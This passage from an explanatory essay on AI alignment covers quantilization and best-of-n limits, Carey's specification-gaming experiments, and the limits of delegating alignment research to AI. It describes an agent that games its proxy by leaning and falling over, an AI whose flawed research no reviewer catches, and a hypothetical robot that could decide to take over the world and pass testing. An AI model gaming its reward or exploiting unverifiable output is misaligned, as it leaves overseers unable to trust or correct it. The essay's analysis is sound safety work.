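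Picking the best of n drafts has a similar limit, since it makes any particular draft at most n times as likely. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) finds that when this method over-optimises the proxy, a softer version does better under some conditions.

Long tasks weaken the bound further. If a quantilizer keeps the top 10% at each of three steps, a particular sequence of actions can become 1,000 times as likely (10 × 10 × 10). MIRI acknowledges that quantilizers do badly in repeated games and when ordinary actions tend to have extremely good or bad results.

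*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows that the guarantee also needs a limit on how far the proxy can underestimate performance. Carey tested the method in three simulated environments. In one, a jumping robot was supposed to move forward, but its proxy measured how far it leaned. An agent that maximised the proxy leaned forward and fell over.

Quantilizers did better than the maximising agent in all three environments. They did clearly better than simple imitation of the demonstrations only with the jumping robot, and somewhat worse in the other two environments. One of those two was a pinball game, the only environment where the theory offered a guarantee. If imitation works about as well, the main benefit may come from having good demonstrations, which somebody has to produce. The robot task alone required 3,835.

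### Work that nobody can do

Nobody can demonstrate a task that no person knows how to do. The cost rule also needs a change, because "do it yourself" is no longer an option and D has no value. The alternative is to go without the result. If a good result is worth G, delegation pays when

pG > S/N + R + C + qL

People can still judge the results of some of these tasks. Marklund and colleagues give the example that people could reward an AI for curing cancer without knowing how to cure it themselves. Doctors could test a proposed cure on patients. Other results are much harder to judge, including some from *alignment research*, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend. An AI might argue convincingly that a training method will keep far more capable systems under control, but make a mistake that no reviewer can find.

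If nobody can tell good results from bad ones, checking won't stop any of the bad ones. As with the belt buckles and the drug, the more harm a bad result would do, the more confident people need to be that a result is good before they use it. But if they can't judge results, they can't count the good ones, so they don't know how much confidence is justified.

John Wentworth argues in *Alignment as Translation* that one part of alignment, translating human concepts into terms the system uses, can't be delegated. Even if computing power and information became almost free, so that software could predict the physical world in perfect detail, people would still need to specify what they wanted, and a model that represents the world as atoms and fields contains no ready-made concept of a tree or a person.

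Handing the translation to an AI is circular. Wentworth compares it to teaching English to a Korean speaker who doesn't know they are supposed to be learning a language. Once they understand "please learn this language", examples can teach them the rest, but somebody else has to translate that first request correctly. Training with rewards doesn't avoid this problem, because the trainer has to know which translations to reward.

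A commenter objected that an AI would probably develop concepts at many levels, as people do. Wentworth replied that an AI's concepts help only to the extent that they match human ones. Language models have since strengthened the objection, because they use words like "tree" much as people do. Wentworth's reply still holds to some extent for a phrase like "under human control", because even people disagree about what it means in unfamiliar situations.

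Another commenter argued for delegating anyway. If an AI works slowly and people can undo what it does, that might remove about 95% of the problems. People could start with simple tasks they can check, move on to harder ones as they gain confidence, and use the first system to help design a second that removes 99%. Each stage would carry some risk, but the commenter thought it could be reasonably small.

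Wentworth doubts that the second system would be better in the way that matters. Suppose an AI answers 1,000 research questions and gets 50 wrong. If researchers recognise and correct 40 of the mistakes, the error rate falls to 1%. They need new evidence to find the other ten, such as an experiment whose result doesn't depend on the AI's judgment. Asking the same AI to review its answers more carefully may not provide any. Wentworth also expects most of the value and most of the risk to lie in the last few percent.

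The case for delegating research to an AI is strongest for the parts that produce such evidence. An AI can design an experiment or look for counterexamples to a proposed method, and people can often check the outcome even if they wouldn't have thought of the idea. Going without the AI's help may also be dangerous. If companies will build more capable systems regardless, G includes the harm that good alignment research would prevent. That is a reason to accept more risk, but not to rely on a result because it sounds convincing.

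Testing the finished system may also fail to reveal a dangerous flaw. *Risks from Approximate Value Learning* describes a hypothetical household robot that has learned human values almost perfectly, but has a 1 in 100,000,000 chance each second of deciding to take over the world. It would have about a 73% chance of getting through a year of tests without incident, and would take about three years on average to fail. Testing 1,000 robots at once would reduce the average wait for the first failure to about 28 hours, but the test is useful only if people can recognise the failure and stop it.
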